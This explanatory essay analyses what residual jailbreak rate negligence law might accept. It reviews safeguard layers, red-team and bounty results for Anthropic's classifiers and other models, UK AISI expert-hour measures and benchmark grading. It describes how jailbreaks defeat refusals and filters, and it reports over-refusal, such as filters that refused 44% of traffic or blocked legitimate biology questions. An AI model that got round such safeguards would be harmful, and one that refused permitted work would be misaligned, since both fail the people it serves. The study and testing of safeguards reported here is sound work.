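# What residual jailbreak rate would count as reasonable care under negligence law

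## Negligence and the jailbreak rate

Negligence is the part of civil law that makes people and companies pay for injuries they cause through carelessness. Each US state has its own version, built up mostly from judges' decisions, but the central standard is much the same in every state. It requires reasonable care, meaning the care that a reasonably prudent person or company would take in the circumstances. Negligence law covers new activities by default, so no legislature had to pass a law for it to apply to the companies that build AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

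These companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or planning a suicide, and put further safeguards around the model. Some attempts to get such help still succeed. A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. If someone is harmed after a jailbreak, a court may have to decide whether the developer was careless to leave the model open to it and so, indirectly, how often a careful developer's safeguards may fail.

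As of December 5, 2026, no court appears to have ruled on how robust a model's refusals must be. The closest suits have settled or are still at an early stage. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida federal case about a companion chatbot, survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025 and settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (February 2026). The same article noted that the San Francisco court hearing *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, had not yet resolved duty, defect or causation. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes a February 2026 order that grouped twelve suits over psychological harm from ChatGPT before one California court, but the order did not decide any question of care. In April, a federal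 judge refused to dismiss or pause a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That ruling did not address care either, because the argument was about overlap with the state proceedings.

In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ruled on one kind of safeguard, keeping an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked after his former girlfriend sued (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). The order covered only his access and did not decide how the model should have answered him. Plaintiffs continue to file new complaints. One, reported in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that the chatbot drew up a plan for a North Carolina woman to kill her husband.

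Courts could take a long time to clarify when a developer is liable for failing to fit reasonably effective safeguards against misuse. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that most viable tort claims settle before judgment and the rest can take years. They thought it unclear when courts would impose this liability. Two years later, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan still found its extent unclear. Some people in the industry seem to believe a developer should bear no liability for what others do with its model, a view he calls indefensible.

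### What a plaintiff has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The plaintiff must prove each by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not.

The judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care to this kind of plaintiff. In most cases nobody disputes duty, because courts recognize a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others, but it becomes contentious when a user of the model injures someone else. If the judge finds no duty, the case ends, however weak the safeguards were.

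Evidence about jailbreak rates matters most to the element of breach, which means failure to take reasonable care. The jury ordinarily decides breach, but a judge can decide it if the evidence could reasonably support only one answer. The standard is objective. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert must both know what a reasonably prudent AI modeler would know, and that ignorance of a commonly used technique is no excuse. Jurors may hear how the burden of a further precaution compares with the harm it would have averted (the Hand formula), and what other firms ordinarily do, though an entire industry can fall short of reasonable care.

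The lack of an agreed measure of reasonable care is also a problem here. Choi observes that the reasonableness standard works well only when a community broadly agrees on its norms, and that software engineers have argued for decades over what "reasonable" development practice is. He also found little help in the main US government framework for managing AI risk, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In it, the institute leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment and concedes that experts do not agree on how to measure the risks.

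To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness, and that the link between the two is not too remote or unforeseeable. Juries normally decide both questions. A developer might argue that it could not have foreseen how a malicious user hijacked its model, but Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated attacks by hijackers as foreseeable. The argument is also harder to make if the developer has publicly warned of that kind of misuse.

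Damage, finally, means an actual injury, and the jury sets the amount of compensation. Bodily harm and property damage qualify easily, but purely financial loss and emotional distress often do not. A developer could release a model with terrible safeguards and owe nothing in negligence if no injury resulted.

Proving breach could be expensive because the evidence is in the developer's training records and test results. To ease that burden, Ramakrishnan proposes a doctrine, not part of current law, that would let a jury infer carelessness from the mere fact that a model "malfunctioned". One of his several possible definitions of a malfunction is behavior that goes against the developer's own specific intentions. Read literally, that definition would cover every jailbreak, since a jailbreak is by definition help that the developer meant to withhold. He probably doesn't want to go that far,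 given his worries elsewhere about excessive liability for misuse.

### No hindsight

A jury should judge the developer's care by what the developer knew, or should have known, when it acted. A successful jailbreak does not prove that a careful company would have found the gap in the safeguards first, even if the gap looks obvious after an injury. Choi's reasonable modeler has to keep up with established methods but need not adopt cutting-edge research that few people have put into practice.

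It is hard to say when a developer acted if the model runs on its own servers. The developer can monitor how people use the model and change the safeguards at any time, so its conduct continues after launch. A jailbreak that nobody could have anticipated in March may be common knowledge by June, and a developer that has done nothing about it by September is in a much worse position. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer loses this ability to monitor and correct the model on release, so most of the argument about care will concern the decision to release it at all.

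Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat a safeguard, helps a developer find gaps, but a plaintiff's lawyer can later use the same report to show that the developer knew about them. Ramakrishnan thinks the prospect of liability discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks for this sort of reason. Not testing is also risky, because a jury could find that a prudent developer would have tested.

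### How a deployed model resists harmful requests

Developers generally rely on several layers of safeguards.

The first is refusal training. A newly trained language model predicts how a text is likely to continue and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers then train it further, on examples of good answers and with a scoring system that rewards the responses they want, until it usually declines dangerous requests. This training adjusts a vast array of numbers that nobody can read as a list of rules, so no line of code forbids a given answer. The model has a strong tendency to refuse, but an unusual input can overcome that tendency, and it may weaken over a long conversation.

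Filters sit outside the model. An input filter checks the user's request, an output filter checks the draft answer, and either can block the exchange or divert it. For example, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed queries on some topics to a less capable model. A filter that is too loose lets harmful material through. One that is too strict causes over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a chemistry teacher's question that a poisoner might also ask.

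Account monitoring uses automated systems and human reviewers to find suspicious patterns across many requests. It can catch a person who spreads a dangerous project over dozens of innocent-looking questions. But it often detects misuse only after it has happened, it needs staff, and a banned user may come back under another name.

A developer can also limit who gets access, by requiring proof of age, identity or profession before it unlocks certain abilities, or by giving a powerful model only to selected organizations at first. OpenAI, for example, asks users to verify their identity in the program for high-risk cybersecurity work that it announced in February 2026. But people can fake or steal credentials, and an approved user can turn out to be malicious. Tight limits also shut out many people who would find the model useful.

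Layering safeguards helps, though less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. If refusal training and a filter each missed one harmful request in ten, one in a hundred would get past both if their failures were independent. But an adaptive adversary studies the safeguards and changes approach after each failure to find inputs that defeat both.

Ramakrishnan calls the safeguards on hosted models "decidedly imperfect" but still a source of substantial protection, which seems a fair reading of the evidence. He cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. In December 2025 the institute reported finding vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, although for some kinds of request the best-protected models took longer and more sophisticated attacks to break. By contrast, anyone with modest technical skill can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals,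 and the developer's filters and monitoring don't cover downloaded copies. Researchers have been trying to build safeguards that survive such tampering, so far without success.

### What the rate measures

The residual jailbreak rate is the share of harmful attempts that still succeed with all safeguards in place, for a stated attacker, topic and number of tries. Most benchmarks instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed in a given test. That test may cover only the model itself, without the filters and monitoring deployed with it.

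A jailbreak rate is usable only if it is reported with the topic of the requests, the skill and resources of the attacker, the number of tries, and what counts as a success. Suppose two developers each announce a rate of 2%. The first let ordinary users make one attempt each at getting advice on dangerous drug doses, and counted any reply short of a flat refusal as a success. The second gave skilled testers 200 tries each at getting instructions for a biological weapon, counted only complete and correct answers, and found that 2% of the testers got one.

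The second system is much harder to break. If each try at the first system had an independent 2% chance of success, a user who made 50 tries would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. After 200 tries the probability would be 98%, compared with 2% for the second developer's testers. Real tries are not independent, because a model may refuse some requests every time, and an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. Even so, a jury would learn very little from a 2% rate without knowing how many tries it covers.

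The definition of success also matters because a strict scoring rule counts a vague or wrong answer as a safeguard failure, even though the answer may give the user nothing that a library would not. Lawyers for an injured plaintiff will care about uplift, meaning how much the model's help raised the chance or scale of harm beyond what the user could have managed without it.

Jailbreak rates could also matter to causation. Choi expects some developers to claim that additional safety measures would not have prevented the injury. If a missing filter would have cut the rate from 2% to 1%, and every attempt that got past the better system would also have got past the weaker one, the chance that the filter would have stopped the attempt that caused the injury is exactly 50%, just short of "more likely than not". A cut to 0.5% would raise that chance to 75%. In practice, the parties may have the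 chat logs and could test the actual conversation against the better filter, which would be far better evidence than a ratio. Still, a plaintiff who can show only that the developer might have done slightly better will have difficulty proving causation.

### Strict liability and product liability

Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care does not pay damages, even if its model contributed to a serious injury. Strict liability would require it to pay however careful it was, so a low jailbreak rate would reduce the number of injuries it had to pay for but would not be a defense to any of them. Courts apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are hesitant to add to that list.

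Product liability, which applies to sellers of defective products, combines strict rules with rules much like negligence, in proportions that vary by state. The main difference from negligence is that the jury examines the condition of the product rather than the developer's conduct.

US courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. Ramakrishnan knew of no state court that had clearly resolved the point for software in general. Lawyers also disagree about what the *Garcia* court did. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025), in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*, read the ruling as treating the app as a product, while the Mondaq article describes the question as still open. OpenAI has argued in a motion to a Florida federal court that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

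In an abstract featured in Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026), the law professor Mark Geistfeld would classify AI outputs as products or services depending on whether one can judge their safety without examining the provider's conduct. A companion chatbot marketed to teenagers would be a product, and AI-written fiction would be a service.

A negligence claim can proceed without settling whether an AI system is a product. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that the product claims in that case never reached the jury because the court had decided that social media platforms are not products.

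## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and what a strong safeguard costs

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has a safeguard called constitutional classifiers, a set of filters that sort text into harmful and harmless. Anthropic has published both how often attackers get past the filters and what they cost to run. This makes the safeguard the best-documented case for a court that wants to know what a careful developer could have done and what it would have cost.

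### How the filters work

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. Anthropic's example allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) turned such rules into filters. They had a language model with no refusal training write requests that fell under each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. They then produced more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. With these labelled examples, they trained an input filter and an output filter. The output filter scores Claude's answer as Claude writes it and can cut it off midway. If a new danger turns up, the team can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the filters without changing Claude.

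Each filter produces a score, and the developer decides how high a score must be before the system blocks anything. A lower threshold misses fewer attacks but refuses more harmless requests, so the method's failure rate depends on the threshold Anthropic picks. This could matter a good deal in a negligence case, because the developer partly chose the failure rate and there will probably be a document recording that choice.

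### The tests in the January 2025 paper

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the filters, and it is easy to run the results together.

The team tested an early prototype through a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It invited 405 people, and 183 actively took part. They had to get Claude to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward was $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all ten. The team's average estimate of the total effort was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies on participants' reports of their own hours, so it may be too high.

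Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Participants submitted 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine reports reached that level on more than six questions. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, nearly all of it for partial successes.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set the bar at a universal jailbreak, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would also show a worrying gap. The team set it that high because a novice needs help with many steps of a weapons project and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, which is roughly what the best participant managed, and needs one at all ten independent steps of a project, the chance of success is about 0.6%. That argument is fair for weapons of mass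 destruction, but it doesn't carry over to most injuries that end up in civil court, where Willison's objection seems stronger. One answer about a drug dose, for example, can be enough to kill somebody.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues called its refusal rates impractical, and a court seems very unlikely to require a safeguard that refuses so many requests.

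So the team built a cheaper version, with smaller filter models and a much longer list of permitted content, and aimed it only at chemical weapons. They tested it with computer-generated attacks instead of human attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own summary of the work, reports that 86% of the attacks succeeded against Claude with refusal training alone and 4.4% succeeded with the filters on. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. They also added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. The extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, so the average understates the effect on chemists and their students.

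One system withstood thousands of hours of attack and a different one increased refusals by 0.38%, so a lawyer for Anthropic could not accurately attribute both results to the same filters.

Success rates from different tests in the same paper are hard to compare. When the team replayed a sample of the human participants' prompts to a Claude model with refusal training but no filters, about 14% succeeded. In the computer-generated test, 86% succeeded against an unfiltered Claude. The two tests used releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few months apart, but most of the gap probably comes from the prompts. Many participants had watered down their questions to get past the filters, so even a full answer from any model would contain less that was harmful. With both filters on, the success rate for the human prompts fell to 0.5%.

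### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version of the system that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. The challenge ran from February 3 to February 10, 2025, and had eight questions. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. The number of people who tried may have been larger, because the company's chart shows all 339 passing the first question.

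The filters held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four entrants got detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them, a two-person team, had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

The developer's expert witness could describe this as one universal jailbreak in 300,000 chats, and the plaintiff's could say that the safeguard lasted less than a week. Both would be accurate, but a jury would also need to know the test conditions. Anthropic points to two that favored the attackers. An automated grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real poisoner could learn only by trying the recipe. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed the filters' weaknesses. But a real attacker can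 take longer than a week and may have more at stake than a $20,000 prize.

### The 2026 successor

Anthropic's researchers kept attacking the first generation of filters, and the filters did worse than in the early results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities" in 695,000 queries by bounty participants. A high-risk vulnerability is a method that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Four of the 13 methods worked on all eight questions. The finders reported that these four took an average of 27 hours each to discover.

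The attacks that got past the filters tended to make the model less capable. On a test of PhD-level science questions, Claude's accuracy dropped from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. The gap between those two results made the researchers worry that someone could find an attack that weakens the model less.

Anthropic made two main changes. The new filter reads the request and the answer together, so it can catch an answer that looks innocent on its own. Anthropic also stopped running a compute-heavy filter on every exchange. Instead, a check called a probe, which takes very little compute, reads signals Claude has already computed while writing and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger filter. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges.

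Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new filters add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0, compared with an added cost of 23.7% in the 2025 paper. The new system needs 3.5% of the computing that the first-generation filters needed. A developer that left out such filters in 2026 would have trouble arguing that they were too expensive to run.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Bounty participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. That is about 5 high-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts, compared with 19 per million for the old filters. At the old rate, testers would have expected 3.7 discoveries in 198,000 attempts, and would have made one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The new system is probably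 better, given its design, but one discovery is too few to show by how much.

A bounty program can miss universal jailbreaks that exist. Cunningham and colleagues built an intermediate version in which bounty participants also found no universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside the program later found some, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

The size of the drop in over-refusal depends on the baseline. The new system flagged 0.05% of the Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a trial where it scored conversations without blocking them. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison of systems gives the first generation a refusal rate of 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The one-third figure is safer to quote because it comes from a single study. The intermediate version had a lower refusal rate, 0.036%, so the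 last redesign slightly increased refusals while reducing the compute required.

### Claude Fable, Claude Mythos and GPT-6

Those refusal rates come from narrowly targeted filters. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader filters, covering cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. These filters sent requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions. Approved organizations can use Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted.

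Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing on its cybersecurity filters found no universal jailbreak. It also disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one during brief testing. Anthropic's system card, the document of test results that accompanied the release, concluded that breaking these safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

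Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models. Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everybody, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could produce the same results. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The company also wrote that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible".

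That June, Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek on another disputed case, in which a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

The caution affected biology users most. Anthropic acknowledged that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic, even though it knew many of the queries would be legitimate. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests that most of the blocked questions had been harmless.

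The system card for Fable 5.1, from September 2026, describes the results in words. It says the safeguards cause fewer false alarms than those of Fable 5 at launch, but still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. It also says Anthropic had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Critical is the top of five bands on a scale that Anthropic had proposed that summer. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. If the system card uses that scale, its statement does not rule out jailbreaks in the next band down, High.

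*The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), describes a drawback of safeguards that refusal rates don't measure. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber filters interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The post also notes that in Anthropic's own attack tests, the weaker fallback model gave the answer in every successful break. This may reassure people who worry about what the strongest model can do, but an injured plaintiff would not care which of the company's models had answered.

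In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 under the same arrangement, in which Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and users must apply for access to Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI credits new training methods for the improvement, so the figure seems to describe the model's own refusals, without the filters and account monitoring that OpenAI also uses. The residual rate with those safeguards on should be lower. OpenAI also cites internal and external testing for its view that Astra is significantly harder to jailbreak.

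### The figures side by side

| Published | System and topic | Attacker | Failure measure | Over-refusal | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | Prototype filters, weapons of mass destruction | 183 bounty participants, about 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak in 113 reports | About 44% of traffic refused | High |
| Jan 2025 | Cheaper filters, chemical weapons | Computer-generated attacks | 4.4% succeeded (86% without filters) | 0.38 points added | 23.7% added |
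| Feb 2025 | Public challenge, chemical weapons | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | Four entrants answered everything, one with a universal jailbreak | – | – |
| Jan 2026 | First-generation filters, retested | Bounty participants, 695,000 queries | 13 high-risk methods (19 per million queries) | 0.073% of traffic | Baseline for the next row |
| Jan 2026 | Successor filters, weapons of mass destruction | Bounty participants, 198,000 attempts | 1 high-risk method (5 per million attempts) | 0.05% of traffic | 3.5% of baseline, or about 1% added |
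| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, cybersecurity | Bounty participants, over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | Under 5% of sessions diverted, all topics | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 with new filter | One known technique | Under 1% get through | Higher than at launch | – |
| Sept 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, cybersecurity | Anthropic's assessment | No evidence of a critical jailbreak | Lower than Fable 5 at launch | – |
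| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity | OpenAI's jailbreak tests | 8.5% not refused (GPT-5.6 Sol: 41%) | – | – |

A dash does not mean zero.

The failure column mixes at least three kinds of measurement. The 4.4% is the share of a fixed set of prompts that produced a harmful answer. The 5 per million is the number of distinct, broadly effective methods that people discovered, divided by the number of prompts they entered, including failed attempts. Because these figures measure different things, the almost 9,000-fold difference between them does not show how much Anthropic's filters improved in a year. The two rows for January 2026 use the same measure and show a less than fourfold improvement, subject to the statistical doubt already described, but the filters in those rows guarded different Claude models.

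OpenAI's 8.5% can't be compared with any Anthropic figure, because each company wrote its own test prompts and OpenAI seems to have tested the model alone. The result for the new Fable 5 filter is narrower still, since it covers a technique that Anthropic had already trained the filter to stop.

In the over-refusal column, the 0.38 is an increase over what Claude already refused, while the 0.073% and 0.05% are shares of all traffic that the filters flagged. Some of that flagged traffic may have been harmful, so these two figures probably overstate how often the filters were wrong. The Fable figure counts sessions, each of which can contain dozens of requests. It also counts diversions to a weaker model, which inconvenience users less than refusals do.

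### Limits of the evidence

Anthropic wrote the questions, built the automated graders and decided what counted as a universal jailbreak. Outsiders did much of the attacking, and government testers in the US and UK have examined some of the systems, but most of the published numbers come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in good results. To its credit, it has also published unfavorable results, including the 27-hour figure. Tests that developers don't control are a better check, and their results vary more widely.

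A court would probably reject one of Anthropic's scoring decisions. During the bounty on the prototype, a participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let users see up to 128 tokens (roughly a paragraph) of an answer after the filter had flagged it. They excluded the report because the filter itself had worked. That is reasonable in a study of filters, but the safeguard would still have failed someone hurt by the leaked text, so a residual jailbreak rate ought to include errors in the software around the filter.

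The published figures also don't cover the whole burden of the safeguards. Computing and refusals are the easy parts to measure. In the month before the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic also moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. It required business customers to let it keep their Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days to look for new attacks. Some customers may consider this a heavier burden than an occasional refusal. A smaller developer couldn't easily match the staffing, even if the filters cost almost nothing to run.

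The classifiers' most serious limit for negligence law is the range of topics they cover. Anthropic built them for weapons and cyberattacks, where the worst case is a catastrophe. Current lawsuits mostly concern suicide, psychological harm and violence by individual users, and a failure rate for nerve-agent questions doesn't measure how well a model handles those risks. In the system card for Fable 5, for example, Anthropic expressed confidence about cybersecurity but reported that the model had got somewhat worse at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this problem by changing the standing instructions Claude receives on Claude.ai.

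The method might also be harder to apply to such conversations without doing harm. A rule against mustard gas recipes is fairly easy to write, and few people have an innocent need for such a recipe. But many people who mention suicide to a chatbot are looking for help, and a filter that cut them off could harm them.

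## Red-team tests and why one model has many jailbreak rates

The UK AI Security Institute provides an outside check on the safeguards of several developers, including Anthropic. Its staff pose as attackers and try to get leading models to give answers that break the developer's rules. They describe a safeguard's strength mainly by how long an expert takes to defeat it. Academic researchers usually report a jailbreak rate, which for a single model can be almost anywhere between 0 and 100 percent.

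### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares biological misuse tests of two AI systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public. The later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, because the tester had to develop a new universal jailbreak. Even so, the institute broke the safeguards of both systems, and of every other system whose safeguards it had tested.

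The fortyfold increase comes from comparing two systems that the institute does not name, so it may not describe one company's progress. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025), one of its researchers, said that some recent models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. If models of similar age can differ tenfold, some of the fortyfold increase may be a difference between developers. The 10-minute figure also understates the effort the attack required, since someone else had already found the weakness.

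Resistance to jailbreaks varies even more by topic than by developer. Davies described a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. The institute also found that models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak. It does not break down its results for the other topics, so the 10-minute figure may not apply to suicide or stalking.

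More capable models have not been much harder to jailbreak. The institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributes most of the differences to the effort developers put into building and testing their defenses. This is relevant to breach because developers choose how much effort to make.

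These times can become outdated quickly. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation replaces some of the expert's work with computing, so a system that took an expert seven hours to jailbreak in 2025 might take much less of the expert's time now if its developer had changed nothing. But developers do make changes, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, although researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Any measurement of robustness therefore needs a date, and a court would want a measurement made close to the time of the injury.

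### Why time may be a better measure than a percentage

A system may refuse nearly every harmful request until someone finds a universal jailbreak, after which anyone who has it can get answers to most of them. A failure rate measured before the discovery is therefore of little use for estimating the risk after it. The number of hours an expert needs to find one gives some idea of how long the low rate will last.

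The time and skill a jailbreak requires also indicate who could use it to cause harm. Almost anyone can copy a method from a public forum in an evening. A jailbreak that takes a specialist seven hours to develop is too difficult for most people, at least until a specialist posts the method. The institute expects that a novice would have needed far longer.

The effort can also be measured in money. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. Two of them broke for under $300, and one of those cost $24 to break on cyberattacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one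 with its tools would probably cost more than $14,000. These prices assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, people with expertise found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

FAR.AI's result of zero universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol seems to conflict with the 41% failure rate that OpenAI reported for the same model on its own cybersecurity tests. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's figure left out the filters, which FAR.AI also had to get past. OpenAI had strengthened the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol and left most of the work on the model's own refusals until GPT-6 Astra. The two tests also define success differently. A method that worked on 41% of requests would greatly raise a percentage failure rate, but FAR.AI would not count it as a universal jailbreak. A plaintiff could therefore accurately cite 41% while OpenAI accurately cited zero.

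Davies called the hours needed to find a jailbreak "a pretty rough metric". One team's search is a single observation, and a lucky guess could have cut seven hours to two. Bounty participants averaged 27 hours for each universal jailbreak they found in Anthropic's first-generation filters, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the institute's times because the testers and targets were different.

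Expert hours are also the wrong measure for some injuries. A distressed teenager who rephrases a question once or twice is not searching for a universal jailbreak. For that case, the percentage of realistic conversations in which the model gives a dangerous answer would be more useful.

### Fixed prompts and automated graders

To measure a jailbreak rate, researchers usually start with a fixed list of harmful requests. They apply one or more attacks to each request, send the resulting prompts to the model, and use a grader to decide which answers count as successes. The attack success rate is normally the share of requests with at least one successful answer, so it depends on the list, the attacks and the grader.

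Two benchmarks from 2024 shaped later tests. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced a common test for attacks and defenses and applied it to 18 attack methods and 33 models. Its requests cover subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical and biological harm, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), and it came with a classifier trained to imitate human judgments of the answers. Souly, Lu and colleagues introduced the other benchmark, StrongREJECT, in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). They thought that many published jailbreaks were much less effective than their inventors claimed.

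Some test prompts don't clearly ask for anything prohibited. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten prompts about political activities clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited. In the earlier study, the models answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 prompts without a jailbreak. A plaintiff's expert could call this a shocking failure rate, even though many of the answers broke no rule.

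Souly and colleagues chose the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT more carefully. They checked that leading models refused every prompt and that each had an answer a grader could verify. They also kept only questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing the models' responses would not endanger anybody. A successful jailbreak on StrongREJECT is therefore weak evidence of uplift, because the user could have found the information elsewhere. The set is also too small for fine comparisons, since in the worst case a model's average score is accurate only to within about five points either way, at 90% confidence.

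The grader caused larger errors. Many early studies used a program that searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and counted a success if it found none, so even gibberish counted as a jailbreak. Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (a full jailbreak). On average, the phrase-matching program scored the responses 0.48 higher than the human raters.

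The StrongREJECT grader is a language model with written instructions. It decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is. With both ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing. This grader's scores averaged only 0.01 above the human ratings, and HarmBench's classifier did about as well.

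The choice of grader can still decide the result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight kinds of attack on three small open-weight models. Phrase matching gave one kind a 96.0% success rate, the highest of the eight. When a language model graded the answers using StrongREJECT's instructions, the rate was 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. The researchers read one model's 50 final responses to this attack and found that 31 merely restated the request.

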